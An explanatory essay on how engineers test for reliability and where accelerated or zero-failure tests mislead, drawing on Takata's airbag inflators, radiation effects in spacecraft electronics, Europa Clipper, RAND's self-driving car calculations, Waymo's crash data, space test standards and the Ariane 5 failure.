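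The mechanism itself has stronger support, from several tests by Orbital ATK, a rocket maker working for ten carmakers. The propellant's chemical composition had not changed significantly, which ruled out the kind of chemical decay that heat ageing might have revealed. Pieces of propellant had grown, so their overall density had fallen, but their density measured with gas filling the pores had hardly changed. The extra volume was therefore mostly connected pores that hot gas could enter. X-ray films of inflators firing showed the propellant burning below its surface just before a rupture.

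Takata, Honda and the other carmakers had different interests in where the blame fell, but the laboratories they hired reached the same explanation. The laboratories were not fully independent, since several relied on Takata's records of returned inflators.

### Why the damage was hard to speed up

Once the laboratories knew that the damage required both moisture and temperature cycles, they could try to reproduce it quickly. Fraunhofer added water to propellant and cycled its temperature. Grains grew at the surface but much less in the core, whereas propellant from old cars had changed throughout. The institute thought its cycles were too fast for moisture to reach the core. So an ageing test can include the right stresses and still produce the wrong damage if it applies them too quickly.

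Orbital ATK decided to establish the cause of the ruptures before it began any ageing studies. It warned that a test designed without knowing the cause might match a few field results and still be inaccurate for other inflators and conditions.

Takata had come close to the explanation in 2008, when its reformulated propellant burned too strongly after temperature cycling. A Japanese academic suggested that the cycles were moving moisture to the surface, where the ammonium nitrate recrystallised and burned more aggressively. Takata blamed moisture left over from manufacturing. It lowered the permitted moisture and added a desiccant to absorb water, and the inflators then passed. But the older inflators already in cars had no desiccant, and the important question for them was how much water would get in from outside.

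The company also deceived its customers and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The Department of Justice says executives routinely discussed falsified test reports. In May 2000, for example, three inflators ruptured during validation, and the company's report to the carmaker omitted this. Honest reports might have led customers to examine the design more closely, but they would not have revealed the ageing problem by themselves. Blomquist concludes that the inflators that ruptured from ageing generally had no known manufacturing defect and had apparently passed every test that carmakers required. His conclusion carries more weight than Takata's similar one, because Takata had an obvious reason to blame its customers' specifications.

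For the newer inflators with desiccant, investigators have relied partly on inflators collected from cars as they age. In 2020 NHTSA decided not to recall most of them, about 56 million, although Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Won't Seek Recall of 56M Airbag Inflators* reports that the agency did require Volkswagen to recall about 370,000 cars with one type. Northrop Grumman (2022) continued to monitor inflators from the field and estimate when the chance of failure would reach one in 10,000. Collecting old parts is slower than ageing new ones in an oven, but the old parts have aged under real combinations of heat, humidity and time. The warning can still come late, because the cars with the oldest inflators are already on the road.

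### When slow radiation does more damage

Electronics in space absorb radiation for years. Laboratories usually deliver the same total dose in minutes, assuming that it does the same damage at any speed. That assumption is wrong for some chips with bipolar transistors, which are common in amplifiers and voltage regulators. These chips pass the fast test and then deteriorate more at the slow rate in space, an effect engineers call enhanced low-dose-rate sensitivity.

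*ELDRS in Bipolar Linear Circuits* (Pease, Schrimpf and Fleetwood, 2009) reports that researchers discovered enhanced low-dose-rate sensitivity (ELDRS) in the transistors of bipolar microcircuits in 1991 and demonstrated it in whole circuits in 1994. By 2008, published compilations of test data had identified 30 widely used circuit types as susceptible. The usual explanation is that radiation frees electric charges in a chip's insulating layer. When it frees many at once, they impede one another's movement, and more of them recombine before doing any harm. At a low dose rate, more of them drift to the edge of the silicon and create defects that reduce the transistor's ability to amplify.

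The 2N2222, a common transistor, had degraded 3.9 times as much at a low dose rate as at a high one after a dose of 100 kilorads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). It was already outside its specification after 40 kilorads at the low rate.

The US military's standard radiation test for microcircuits, method 1019 of *MIL-STD-883*, originally made no allowance for this. According to Turflinger (2019), the revision of November 1991 set the dose rate at 50 to 300 rads a second, and a warning about bipolar parts followed in March 1995. Later versions provide for slow tests at about 10 millirads a second. This makes a great difference to the schedule:

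| Dose rate | Time to deliver 100 kilorads |
|---|---|
| 300 rads a second | 6 minutes |
| 50 rads a second | 33 minutes |
| 10 millirads a second | 116 days |

Even the slow test is accelerated. A spacecraft that absorbs 100 kilorads over ten years receives an average of about 0.3 millirads a second, about a thirtieth of the slow test's rate. One precaution is to test slowly and also to a higher dose than the part is rated for. Texas Instruments' *UC1843A-SP QML class V, radiation hardened current-mode PWM controller* describes a power-supply chip that is sensitive to low dose rates. The company rates it for 30 kilorads and tests it to 45 kilorads at the slow rate.

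Laboratories have tried to reproduce the results of slow radiation tests in less time. One method irradiates the chips while they are hot, but its results are inconsistent across chip types. Another gives part of the dose quickly and then switches to a low rate. It has reproduced slow-test results accurately, but it needs many samples, and it is hard to know when to switch. Engineers also can't multiply the damage from a fast test by a standard number, because the difference between fast and slow results depends on the chip. Renesas, another chip maker, tested 13 of its older designs at both high and low rates, with and without power, to find out which were sensitive to the dose rate.

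### Europa Clipper's transistors

Slow exposure can also do less damage to a part than a fast test. Europa Clipper is a NASA spacecraft that will study a moon of Jupiter, where the planet's radiation is intense. In May 2024, five months before the planned launch, NASA learned that some of its transistors might fail at lower radiation doses than specified. They were MOSFETs, which work differently from bipolar transistors and serve as electrical switches across the spacecraft. Replacing them would have made the spacecraft miss its launch period, and the next suitable alignment of the planets was more than a year away.

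The spacecraft will receive its radiation dose over many separate exposures. ABC News' *NASA spacecraft to study Jupiter moon's underground ocean cleared for October launch* reports that it will fly past the moon 49 times, about three weeks apart. Between exposures, MOSFETs partly recover from radiation damage through a process called annealing, especially when they are warm. Jordan Evans, the project manager, told reporters that the spacecraft would stay out of the worst radiation long enough for the transistors to "heal and partially recover between flybys" (quoted in Greshko, 2024).

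To illustrate how much healing between flybys could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that each flyby does 1 unit of permanent damage and 9 units that can heal. Suppose also that 60% of the accumulated healable damage heals before the next flyby. The healable damage then levels off at a peak of 15 units after each flyby. By the 49th flyby, the permanent damage has reached 49 units, so the total is 64. A fast test that delivered all 49 doses without a rest would produce 490 units.

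The permanent part makes up most of the 64 units, and it would keep growing on a longer mission. The Oman Observer reports that annealing cannot restore the real transistors indefinitely either, although the planned mission lasts only four years. Engineers who want to count on recovery therefore have to measure how much damage remains afterward in each type of transistor.

Teams from several laboratories spent four months on tests and analysis. NASA planned to supplement natural recovery by using heaters to bring the electronics of two instruments up to room temperature after each flyby, and to limit damage by switching the radios off for longer near the moon. On 27 August 2024 the review team and NASA's leaders agreed unanimously that the risk to the planned science was acceptably low, and the spacecraft launched that October.

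NASA was more cautious about Starliner than about Clipper that month, partly because Clipper had no crew. The evidence for Clipper was also better suited to the decision, because engineers could irradiate similar transistors on the ground, let them rest and measure how far they recovered. The case for launching still rests on a prediction, since the spacecraft does not reach Jupiter until 2030.

### Harsh tests that look for weak points

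Some harsh tests are meant to find weak points rather than predict a lifetime. In highly accelerated life testing (HALT), engineers apply heat, cold and vibration in increasingly severe steps, usually well beyond what they expect in service, until something breaks. They find out what broke, strengthen it if that is worthwhile, and continue to the next weak point. If a capacitor shakes loose from a circuit board at four times the expected vibration, a drop of glue may fix it, and the engineers don't need to know how many years it would have lasted without the glue.

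Engineers do not convert HALT hours into service hours, so they do not need to choose an acceleration factor. For the same reason, HALT gives no estimate of life, despite its name. Engineers cannot conclude that a product will last ten years because it survived an afternoon of violent shaking. Some failures are also not worth fixing, such as a plastic clip that melts at 130 °C in a device that never gets hotter than 60 °C.

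Engineers who favour HALT can fairly reply that a stronger product often lasts longer. This is most plausible when failure comes from cracks that grow under repeated loads, since each load does less damage to a part with strength to spare. It is much less plausible for slow chemical or physical changes. An afternoon of heat and vibration would not have given water time to diffuse through the seals of Takata's inflators. Engineers could have found that moisture was a weak point by putting damp propellant through temperature cycles, as Takata's own test results suggested in 2008. To estimate how long the inflators would stay safe, they would also have had to measure how fast water got in and how hot the cars became.

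## How much does a long run of passed tests show?

When nothing fails in a test, engineers have no lifetimes to analyse, but they can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The more trials a part passes, the lower the limit. The calculation is short, but it depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook.

### The zero-failure rule

A valve's reliability, R, is the fraction of uses on which it works. If the trials are independent, the chance that the valve passes n in a row is Rⁿ. A valve with 95% reliability has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 trials in a row, and a less reliable valve has a smaller chance. After 59 passes, engineers can therefore claim at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence.

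To find the number of passes for any other claim, set Rⁿ equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence, and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln R

| Reliability claimed | Passes needed at 95% confidence | Passes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A confidence of 95% means that a valve worse than claimed would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It is not the chance that this valve is good enough, which also depends on what engineers believed beforehand, as it did for a single retest.

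The test also rejects many good valves. A valve that fails once in 200 uses fails half as often as a 99% claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials. Engineers can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits one failure, which takes 473 trials to support the same claim. They have to choose the plan in advance, because extending the test only after seeing a failure gives a bad valve a second chance to pass.

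For equipment that runs continuously, the matching rule uses operating time. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is exp(−λT), which equals 5% when λT is about 3. So after T hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. For example, 1,000 hours without a failure support a claim of less than one failure every 333 hours.

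*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a Bayesian estimate for an observer with no useful prior beliefs. After T hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t), so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of surviving another 1,000.

Engineers can add up hours from several units only if the failure rate doesn't change with age. A hundred new Takata inflators watched for one year would have given a hundred inflator-years with no ruptures from ageing.

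### What the rule assumes about the trials

Both rules assume that the trials are a random sample from the operational profile, so that each condition tends to come up as often in the test as in service. Littlewood and Strigini require software test cases to be statistically representative of real inputs. They add that nobody then knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Failure rates measured in AI evaluations depend on the same assumption.

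Suppose 5% of a valve's uses are hot, and it fails in 80% of those but never when cold. Its failure rate in service is then 5% × 80% = 4%. A laboratory runs 299 tests, all cold, and the valve passes every one. By the zero-failure rule, the laboratory claims with 95% confidence that the valve fails less than 1% of the time, although its failure rate in service is 4%.

If the laboratory had drawn its 299 tests at random from service, about 15 would have been hot, and about 12 of those would have failed. The chance of all 299 passing would have been 0.96²⁹⁹, or about 5 in a million. A million cold tests would have produced no failures, but 74 randomly drawn tests would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one.

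The formula uses only the number of passes, so it gives the same result for both sets of tests. The sets differ in how the laboratory chose the tests, which somebody has to record and check separately.

### Reweighting test results to match service

Tests don't have to occur in the same proportions as service if engineers know both sets of proportions. They can measure the failure rate in each condition and then weight it by how common that condition is:

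service failure rate = sum of (share of service × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose the laboratory runs 100 hot tests and 100 cold ones, and 80 of the hot tests fail but none of the cold ones do. The raw failure rate is 40%, far above the true rate for a valve that is rarely hot. If 5% of uses are hot, reweighting gives the correct rate, 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 0% = 4%. For a different customer, with 20% hot uses, the same results predict a failure rate of 16%.

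Testing the rare condition more often than it occurs in service is usually efficient, because engineers know least about it. Three hot tests would almost certainly have exposed this fault, since the valve had less than a 1% chance of passing all three. But three passes would still have been compatible with a hot failure rate as high as 63%, so showing that a valve is reliable when hot takes many more tests than catching this bad one.

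If the laboratory ran no hot tests, the hot failure rate in the sum could be anything from 0% to 100%. After 299 cold passes, the laboratory can conclude from its data only that the cold rate is probably below 1%, and that the service rate is therefore below about 6%. More cold tests can bring that limit down to 5% but no lower. To get below 5%, engineers need hot tests or a physical reason to think that heat makes no difference.

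Reweighting can also fail when the categories are too broad. If a valve sticks only when it is both hot and heavily used, a laboratory that runs its hot tests on lightly used valves will record a low failure rate for "hot", and the weighted total will be too low.

### Developmental and operational tests of military equipment

The US military tests new equipment in two stages. In developmental tests, engineers check it against its specification, mostly under controlled conditions. In operational tests, typical users operate it under conditions meant to resemble real missions. Some equipment has met its reliability goal in the first stage and missed it in the second.

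A difference in operational profile can explain such a result. For example, a hypothetical radio must average 100 hours between failures, and in developmental tests it averages 150. Soldiers then spend a fifth of its operating time driving it over rough ground, where it fails every 10 hours on average. The rest of the time, it still averages 150 hours between failures. The overall failure rate is 0.2 × 1/10 + 0.8 × 1/150, or about one failure every 39 hours.

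Chance can produce the same pattern even if the two tests are identical. Suppose another radio has a true average of 80 hours between failures, and passes a 300-hour test if it fails no more than three times. It has a 48% chance of passing. Normally only equipment that does well in the first stage goes on to the second, so some of it will have done well by luck and will tend to do worse the second time. The people running the two tests may also count failures differently, for example by excluding those they blame on the operator.

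The kinds of failure help to distinguish these explanations. If the radio did well at first only by luck, the operational test should produce more of the same kinds of failure, whereas different conditions should produce new kinds, such as connectors that shake loose on rough ground.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Some reliability requirements are too strict to demonstrate by testing, even if the tests perfectly represent service conditions. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

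By the 3/T rule, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to support that claim, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies.

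One possible solution is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and the only evidence against that is another long run without failures.

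Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But engineers cannot demonstrate that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than expected from independent failures. Different programmers tend to get the same hard inputs wrong. The two isolation valves at Davis-Besse had a similar weakness, since the same wrong setting disabled both.

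The limit is less severe for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received one input a month in service and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the aircraft standard in about 16 days. They warn that this is optimistic, partly because testers must also check whether each answer is right.

Designers can also avoid relying so heavily on one program. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed engineers to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 representative tests, all passed, would support that figure at 95% confidence, which is a lot of work but possible. Separate safety systems then have to provide the rest of the protection.

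### RAND's calculation for self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, companies would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

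That is the easiest version of the problem. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they were 20% better than human drivers. (The last row below allows an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.)

| What testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
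| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

With the same hundred cars, the 11 billion miles would take about 500 years. Human driving would change in that time, and the US death rate had already fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show their cars were safe enough through test driving alone before releasing them. They recommended other kinds of evidence, pilot studies, and regulations that change as results come in.

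### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

The RAND calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car, but engineers normally know something about its design, its earlier versions and its performance in simulation. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) argues that using this knowledge can bring substantial advantages if the design justifies strong expectations of safety.

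Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can supply confidently. In the conservative version, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses the complete set of probabilities that gives the most pessimistic answer while still fitting those beliefs.

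A simple version shows how it works. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. The most pessimistic assumption is that, if they are right, the rate is exactly a tenth, and if they are wrong, it is barely above the human rate, where driving takes longest to expose the problem. After n hundred million miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are:

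odds after = odds before × exp(0.981 × n)

The 0.981 is the difference between the two death rates, 1.09 and 0.109. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence.

| Confidence before driving | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high confidence beforehand could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. But the table also shows that most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. Engineers who start at 90% confidence reach only 95% after driving 76 million miles, so someone who doubts the 90% has little reason to accept the 95%.

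Littlewood and Strigini had anticipated this problem. They accept that prior beliefs count, but they want scientific grounds for them, and they doubt that a good development process supplies enough. If a company has used the same process for ten products and all ten met their targets, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next product an 11/12 chance of meeting its target. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, even if the new product is similar to the old ones. Prior evidence can also omit the same conditions as the tests. If a company's simulations contain no snow, for example, they can't justify confidence about how the system will perform in snow.

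Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they never try. He agrees that quantifying it is unlikely to be practical in every case. His view is compatible with the older argument, which is about extremely low failure rates and does not rule out measuring moderate ones.

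*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, which requires less evidence at the start. A company puts a few vehicles into use, predicts the chance of failure only over a limited period ahead, and expands as safe operation accumulates. A short period helps because, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours but a 99% chance of surviving the next 10. Staged deployment limits how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak, though some of them still have to accept a risk that nobody has measured.

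### What Waymo's fleet has added

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven almost as far as the 275 million miles in RAND's zero-failure calculation for deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in three months. At that pace, Waymo would still need more than fifty years to reach the 11 billion miles in RAND's table.

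The fleet has not met RAND's condition of no deaths, however. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, published on Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts even if the Waymo car was not to blame. The distance required is 275 million miles with no deaths, but about 435 million with one. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

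The miles also come from many versions of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires test evidence to come from the same version that the safety claim covers. Applied strictly, this rule would discard most of Waymo's record with every update. Counting the old miles is reasonable if there is separate evidence that the update made nothing worse.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 under the human benchmark. Even if that benchmark were five times too high, the corrected figure would be about 12, and chance would rarely reduce 12 to 3. RAND's table gives 11 billion miles for detecting a 20% improvement in the death rate, but detecting a 95% improvement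 takes far fewer miles.

Waymo calculated those figures itself, but IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, has made an independent comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall 68% therefore depends partly on how Waymo's miles were divided among the cities.

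Waymo tries to deal with this by reweighting its human benchmark to match the places and types of road where its cars drive, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. It cannot adjust for some factors, such as the time of day, and the comparison leaves out motorways. The areas covered also get practically no snow, so no reweighting of these miles can show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

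In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to the Tucson.com article. The cars could have driven any number of miles on city streets without trouble and still not revealed that problem.

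## How do engineers decide which conditions a test must reproduce?

Engineers work out how a part could fail, then test the handful of combinations of conditions that could make it fail. They have to choose these conditions before they start counting passes, because no number of passed tests makes up for a condition that every test left out. They can't test every combination. If a part faces six stresses in service, and each can be low, normal or high, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, without counting the different orders in which the stresses could occur.

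### Choosing the tests for one valve

An invented example is a valve in a plant that heats its machines with hot oil. The valve stays open for months and has to shut off the oil if a pipe breaks. The engineers who plan its qualification tests start by describing its life from factory to disposal. A lorry carries it to the plant in cold winter weather, and it then spends ten years in oil at up to 180 °C. Once a year the plant shuts down, and the valve closes, cools and reopens. In an emergency it closes against full flow. When workers remove it at the end of its life, any hot oil trapped inside could burn them.

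Next, the engineers list the failure mechanisms, using records of similar valves, calculations, and prototypes they have deliberately broken. For each mechanism, they write down the conditions that cause it. For example, oil breaks down and leaves sticky deposits on the valve's stem only if the oil is hot and the valve doesn't move for months.

Engineers also identify which conditions must occur together. Suppose the valve's motor can push with 24 kilonewtons (kN). A clean valve needs 19 kN to close against full flow, and a valve with deposits needs 7 kN to close in still oil, so the valve passes both tests. But after months of service, the motor has to overcome the flow and the deposits at once. If the two forces add up, the valve needs 26 kN to close, and it sticks. The flow test therefore has to use a valve with deposits.

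Engineers then set the test levels and margins. If they calculate a temperature of 180 °C, their past calculations have been wrong by up to 10 °C, and they want another 10 °C of margin, they test at 200 °C. They test the whole valve with its own motor and insulation, because insulation that keeps the oil hot may also heat the motor. They record the force throughout each stroke as well as whether the valve closed.

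Finally, they record what each test leaves out and what covers the gap.

| Failure mechanism | Conditions needed together | Test | Gap, and what covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits and flow stop the valve | Old deposits, full flow, hot oil | Close a valve with deposits against full flow at 200 °C | Heavier deposits than in the test: yearly friction check |
| Body grips the disc as it cools | Closing hot, then cooling while shut | Close at 200 °C, cool, then open | Other cooling rates: calculation checked against the test |
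| Seal hardens and leaks | Years in hot oil, then pressure | Age seals in hotter oil, then measure leakage | Slow real ageing: inspection of seals from working valves |
| Wiring shakes loose on the lorry | Vibration and cold | Shake a packed valve at −30 °C, then run it | Rougher handling than expected: check on arrival |

The procedure depends most on the list of mechanisms, because it produces no test for a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Engineers can also run the complete valve through some ordinary working days, which may include a condition whose importance nobody has noticed.

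### Environmental tailoring

The US military calls planning tests around the conditions a particular item will face environmental tailoring. The Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, the current edition of its environmental test standard MIL-STD-810, describes how engineers should derive test specifications from those conditions. The standard is best known for its laboratory methods, but the current edition sets no test specifications of its own.

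An older edition, the Department of Defense's *Environmental Test Methods and Engineering Guidelines* (1995), divides the work into three tasks: determining the conditions an item will meet over its life, setting design and test requirements, and then collecting field data to check those requirements. Engineers learn from the field data if, for example, a forecast temperature was too low, but this task is easy to neglect because the item has already passed its tests.

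Tailoring lets engineers add a condition that a standard test would miss, but it also lets a contractor argue for dropping one that is expensive to reproduce. Standards with default values make such omissions easier to notice, because someone has to ask to change the default.

### Temperature and vibration margins

US military space programmes have such defaults in a standard called SSC-S-016, the successor to the SMC standard for space vehicles. Welch (2026), in *Introduction & Application of SSC-S-016*, explains how it sets temperatures. Engineers take the hottest and coldest temperatures that their model predicts and widen the range by 11 °C at each end. They accept each unit over that range and qualify the design over a range 10 °C wider still at each end. For a unit predicted to reach 45 °C:

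acceptance = 45 + 11 = 56 °C

qualification = 56 + 10 = 66 °C

Electronic units must also be tested over a minimum temperature range, from −24 to 61 °C for acceptance and from −34 to 71 °C for qualification. An electronic unit predicted to reach 45 °C would therefore have to work at 61 °C in its acceptance test, and its design would have to be qualified at 71 °C.

The 11 °C allowance comes from about thirty years of comparing predictions with temperatures measured in flight, and should cover about 95% of the differences. The 10 °C allowance is a judgement, generally agreed among contractors, about how much further they could stress hardware without damaging it or significantly shortening its life.

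Engineers usually state vibration margins in decibels. An increase of 3 dB doubles a vibration's power and raises its amplitude by about 41%. NASA's *Payload Vibroacoustic Test Criteria* (2017) sets the qualification test level 3 dB above the maximum expected flight level. That maximum is an estimate, made with 50% confidence, of the level that 95% of flights will not exceed. The estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high, which is one reason to add a margin.

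NASA's *Development of Vibroacoustic and Shock Design and Test Criteria*, from the agency's Marshall centre, starts from a level meant to cover 97.5% of cases and adds no margin. If levels vary between flights with a standard deviation of 3 dB (an invented figure), Marshall's starting level is about 1 dB higher than the agency-wide one, but the agency-wide qualification test is still about 2 dB harsher. The table also includes the defaults of Goddard, another NASA centre.

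| Standard | Qualification | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Space Force, temperature | 10 °C beyond acceptance | 11 °C beyond the model's predictions |
| NASA Goddard, temperature | 10 °C beyond predicted extremes | 5 °C beyond predicted extremes |
| NASA Goddard, structural load | 1.25 times the maximum expected | The maximum expected |
| NASA, random vibration | Maximum expected plus 3 dB, 2 minutes per axis | Maximum expected, 1 minute per axis |
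| NASA Marshall, random vibration | Maximum predicted | 6 dB below qualification |

Standards also set default test durations. The Space Force standard requires 14 cycles between hot and cold to accept an electronic unit and 27 to qualify its design. In the test records that Welch cites, about half the failures appeared in the first cycle, and 14 cycles found about 95% of them. Contractors often propose eight cycles, which he says would find about 85%. He estimates that the shorter test lets another two to four hidden defects through to the assembled spacecraft, and that one to three of these would probably fly. Welch's employer, The Aerospace Corporation, helped develop the standard, but his data cover more than 2,500 units from two separate studies. The percentages presumably count only defects that thermal cycling eventually exposes, so they exclude defects that only some other stress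 would reveal.

If a unit can't tolerate the full temperature range, engineers may use a narrower range with more cycles. They keep this product constant:

number of cycles × (temperature range)^1.4

Acceptance tests usually cycle a unit over a temperature range of 85 °C. A unit limited to a range of 60 °C needs 14 × (85/60)^1.4, or about 23, cycles to undergo the same fatigue as in 14 cycles over the usual range. But the extra cycles cannot reveal a fault that appears only at temperatures outside the narrower range.

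### Test like you fly

Margins protect against a known stress that turns out more severe than expected, but they do little about an event missing from the test or an unfamiliar sequence of events. Space engineers try to catch those with the principle "test like you fly". Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, writing about NASA's Artemis Moon programme, explain that the more closely ground tests replicate flight conditions and mission operations, the lower the risk of surprises, though no programme can follow the principle completely.

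Tests of a complete spacecraft are often gentler than earlier tests, but there is good evidence that they find faults the earlier tests missed. In one of Welch's examples, units designed for temperature ranges 75 to 85 °C wide experience a range of only 30 °C once installed, because heaters and heat pipes even out the temperatures. Yet thermal vacuum tests of 40 assembled US military spacecraft found 130 faults that could have harmed the mission or its reliability. Engineers should have caught 42% of these faults earlier, in tests that included the same environment. Many of the others may have been detectable only in the complete spacecraft.

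White (2008) uses a grid to plan tests in *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*. Each row is a phase of the mission, such as ascent, separation or the first contact with the ground. The columns include the environment, the configuration, the timeline, simultaneous events and the initial conditions. In each cell, engineers note whether they can, can't or should reproduce that feature. In White's example, they can't reproduce the environment in which a satellite searches for the Sun, but they can reproduce the search's timeline and initial conditions. They can therefore still run the search on the ground and cover the missing environment in some other way.

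Engineers then analyse the exceptions. The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance*, which draws on the White and Tilney (2016) *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems*, requires them to trace each chain of faults that could end the mission. They must rule out each chain, preferably with a realistic test, otherwise with a suitable analysis. If they can't rule a chain out by testing, they must report it to the programme's managers as a risk. The Aerospace Corporation's *Integration & Verification Planning* also calls for engineers to justify every departure from the principle.

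The analysis is reliable only if those justifications are accurate. A team may mark a test "can't" when the test is possible but expensive or inconvenient, and possibly nobody will check whether it could have been done.

### The test that Ariane 5 did not get

The first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. Furniss reported in Flight International that it was carrying four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement.

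Ariane 5's inertial reference units and their software were almost the same as those on the older Ariane 4, where they worked well. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds so that Ariane 4's controllers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same.

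During those seconds the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number grew too large to convert. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

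When the error occurred, the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The designers had assumed errors would come from random hardware faults, which a backup could cover. But the backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

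The supplier had tested the inertial reference unit under environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5. More heat or vibration could not expose this fault, because it occurred when a number became too large for the software to convert. Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification.

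The fault could still have appeared in the system tests. Engineers simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment, but replaced the inertial units with software models. They had planned to feed simulated signals to the real units, but changed their minds in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The simulated signals would also have been too imprecise to check navigation accuracy, the real units could not simulate failures on demand, and their timing did not match the test facility's.

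The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but it thought the engineers should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system. A software model is a poor substitute for a real unit that may contain an unknown fault, because its developers can't copy a fault they don't know about.

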